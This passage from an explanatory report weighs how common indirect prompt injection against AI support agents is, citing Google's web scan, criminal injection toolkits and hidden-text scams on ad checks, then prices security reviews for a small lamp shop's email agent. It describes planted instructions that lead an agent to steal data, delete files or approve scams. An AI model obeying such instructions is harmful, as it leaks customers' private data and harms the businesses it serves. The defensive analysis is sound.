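Poor detection probably accounts for part of the low count. Darktrace's *Testing a Prompt injection Attack Against an Enterprise AI Agent* (2026) describes a test email that contained no malware or malicious links and came from a sender with no bad reputation, so the usual warning signs were missing. Darktrace says that its own product caught the email, but it has a commercial interest in saying so. A small firm without such a product might never notice the attack, and one that did notice would be unlikely to report an $89 loss to a vulnerability database.

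Evidence of attempts helps to separate these explanations, because even a failed attempt leaves traces. In April 2026, Google published findings from a search for injected instructions in the Common Crawl web archive. Software looked for well-known phrases, such as commands to ignore instructions. Google's Gemini model then classified the intent of each passage, and people checked the results.

Most of what Google found was harmless or commercial. Some site owners played pranks on AI assistants, tried to keep them away, or wanted them to recommend a business. A small number of pages contained instructions to steal data, and others contained instructions for the reader's AI to delete files. These looked mostly like individual experiments, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. If good defences were the main reason for the low count,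 one would expect many serious but failed attempts.

However, the search could miss many attacks. It covered only public web pages, so it would not find hostile emails sent to a support desk. It also looked for familiar wording, so it could miss an attack written as a false report of a mailbox fault. Google found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025 but did not publish the counts, so the increase could be small, such as from 25 pages to 33.

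Criminals have begun to sell tools for indirect prompt injection. Proofpoint, an email-security company, found them advertised on underground forums and described them as "still experimental" but "explicitly not hypothetical". Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, dates the research to July 2026 and reports that some services cost about $150 a month and help customers create hostile emails and PDF files. Proofpoint had not established that anyone was using these methods widely. According to IT Brief New Zealand, it also said that attackers still rely heavily on deceiving people because that continues to work.

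*Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports real cases of indirect injection on the web. Proofpoint cites one example from Unit 42's work, a scam page with hidden text meant to make automated advertising checks approve it. Like a support agent, those checks have to read whatever a stranger submits.

Another OWASP report, on agent security, seems to contradict the low count. According to Help Net Security's summary, it found that most agent incidents involve prompt injection. The two reports may classify the same events differently, since an agent that leaks a file after reading a hostile document could count as either injection or disclosure. The agent report also contains little about support desks, because most of its new attack data comes from coding agents.

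The count is probably low because serious attacks are still rare, though poor detection also hides some of them. But attacks may not stay rare. Once Telegram users had a method that anyone could copy, they may have used the Instagram flaw to take over thousands of accounts within weeks. A single full-value credit code from the lamp shop's first agent would have paid for a month of the advertised tools.

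### When the review pays for itself

At $100 an hour, the 12-hour review costs $1,200. Suppose it would prevent the $9,000 loss that an hour of fraudulent credit codes could cause under the first design. The review pays for itself if the chance of that loss is greater than:

$1,200 ÷ $9,000 ≈ 13%

This is the chance over the whole period the review remains valid. If nothing important changes for three years, it works out to slightly less than 5% a year.

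The calculation is generous to the review, because it assumes that the review costs no time and always works. Let R be the cost of the review, D the cost of the delay, e the chance that the review prevents the loss, and L the size of the loss. The break-even probability is then:

p = (R + D) ÷ (e × L)

The first agent would have saved nearly seven hours of work a day. If an hour of that work is worth $25, a delay of five working days costs about $830. If the review would prevent the loss four times out of five, the break-even probability rises to:

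($1,200 + $830) ÷ (0.8 × $9,000) ≈ 28%

No one has the data to say how likely such an attack on a lamp shop is, but 28% looks too high while serious attacks remain rare. An owner who considers only stolen credit might reasonably skip the full review.

The owner would still have good reason to do the first two steps. They take three hours and cost $300, and they would have shown that nothing limited the number of codes. They pay for themselves if they have just over a 3% chance of preventing the $9,000 loss. She can then use the findings to decide whether to spend the other nine hours.

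Data exposure changes the answer much more. Suppose the main mailbox contains the details of 5,000 customers, and notifying and helping them after a leak would cost $10 each, or $50,000 in total. The full review then breaks even at 2.4%, or at about 5% after accounting for the delay and the one-in-five chance of failure. These figures are invented, but the $4.99 million average in IBM's 2026 study would be a worse guide because it comes from much larger organisations.

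Even the $50,000 figure excludes most of the harm to customers. If the agent gives a woman's new address to the partner she left, she may be in danger, but the shop may lose only one customer. An owner who counts only the shop's losses will therefore review too little.

The changes that follow a review can cost more than the review. The redesign leaves the owner with two and a half hours of email a day that the first agent would have answered. At $25 an hour, that costs about $15,600 over 250 working days, more than the $9,000 loss. The argument for the more restrictive design is that the first agent could leak private mail and make promises. If stolen credit were the only danger, she should add the cap and keep the rest of the first design. She could recover some of the time by letting a model without tools draft replies to the remaining 30 emails, as long as she reads each draft before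 sending it.

### When a light review is enough

Some bots don't justify a 12-hour review. Suppose the lamp shop wants a website chatbot that answers questions about opening hours and returns from six pages the owner wrote. It has no tools and no access to customer records. If the provider enforces a spending limit, the worst likely loss is $300, with $200 from a wrong answer and $100 from wasted model use. A $1,200 review would cost four times as much as that loss.

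A half-hour check costs $50 and breaks even if the probability of a problem is 17%. That probability is plausible because a chatbot can give a wrong answer without being attacked. The owner confirms that the chatbot's tools are turned off, that its knowledge base contains only her six pages and no customer reviews, and that the spending limit works. She then asks it the questions that customers are most likely to ask. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also treats narrow tasks, such as summarising approved documents, as lower risk.

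A light review is suitable when a bot can't read anything private or change anything valuable, and a wrong answer would do little harm. Read-only access alone doesn't make a bot low-risk, since an agent that only summarises an inbox can still mislead the owner about an invoice. A bot that gives medical advice needs more than a light review even if all its sources are public, because a wrong answer could be harmful.

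Larger firms benefit even more from a light option. Suppose the furniture retailer's departments propose 40 bots and agents a year. Reviewing each for twelve hours would take 480 hours, and managers facing a long queue might switch on their agents without asking. If 30 of the proposals are low-risk and get half an hour each, the total falls to 135 hours, and the other ten still get a full review. The retailer then needs a rule that any bot gets a full review before someone gives it a tool or access to customer records.
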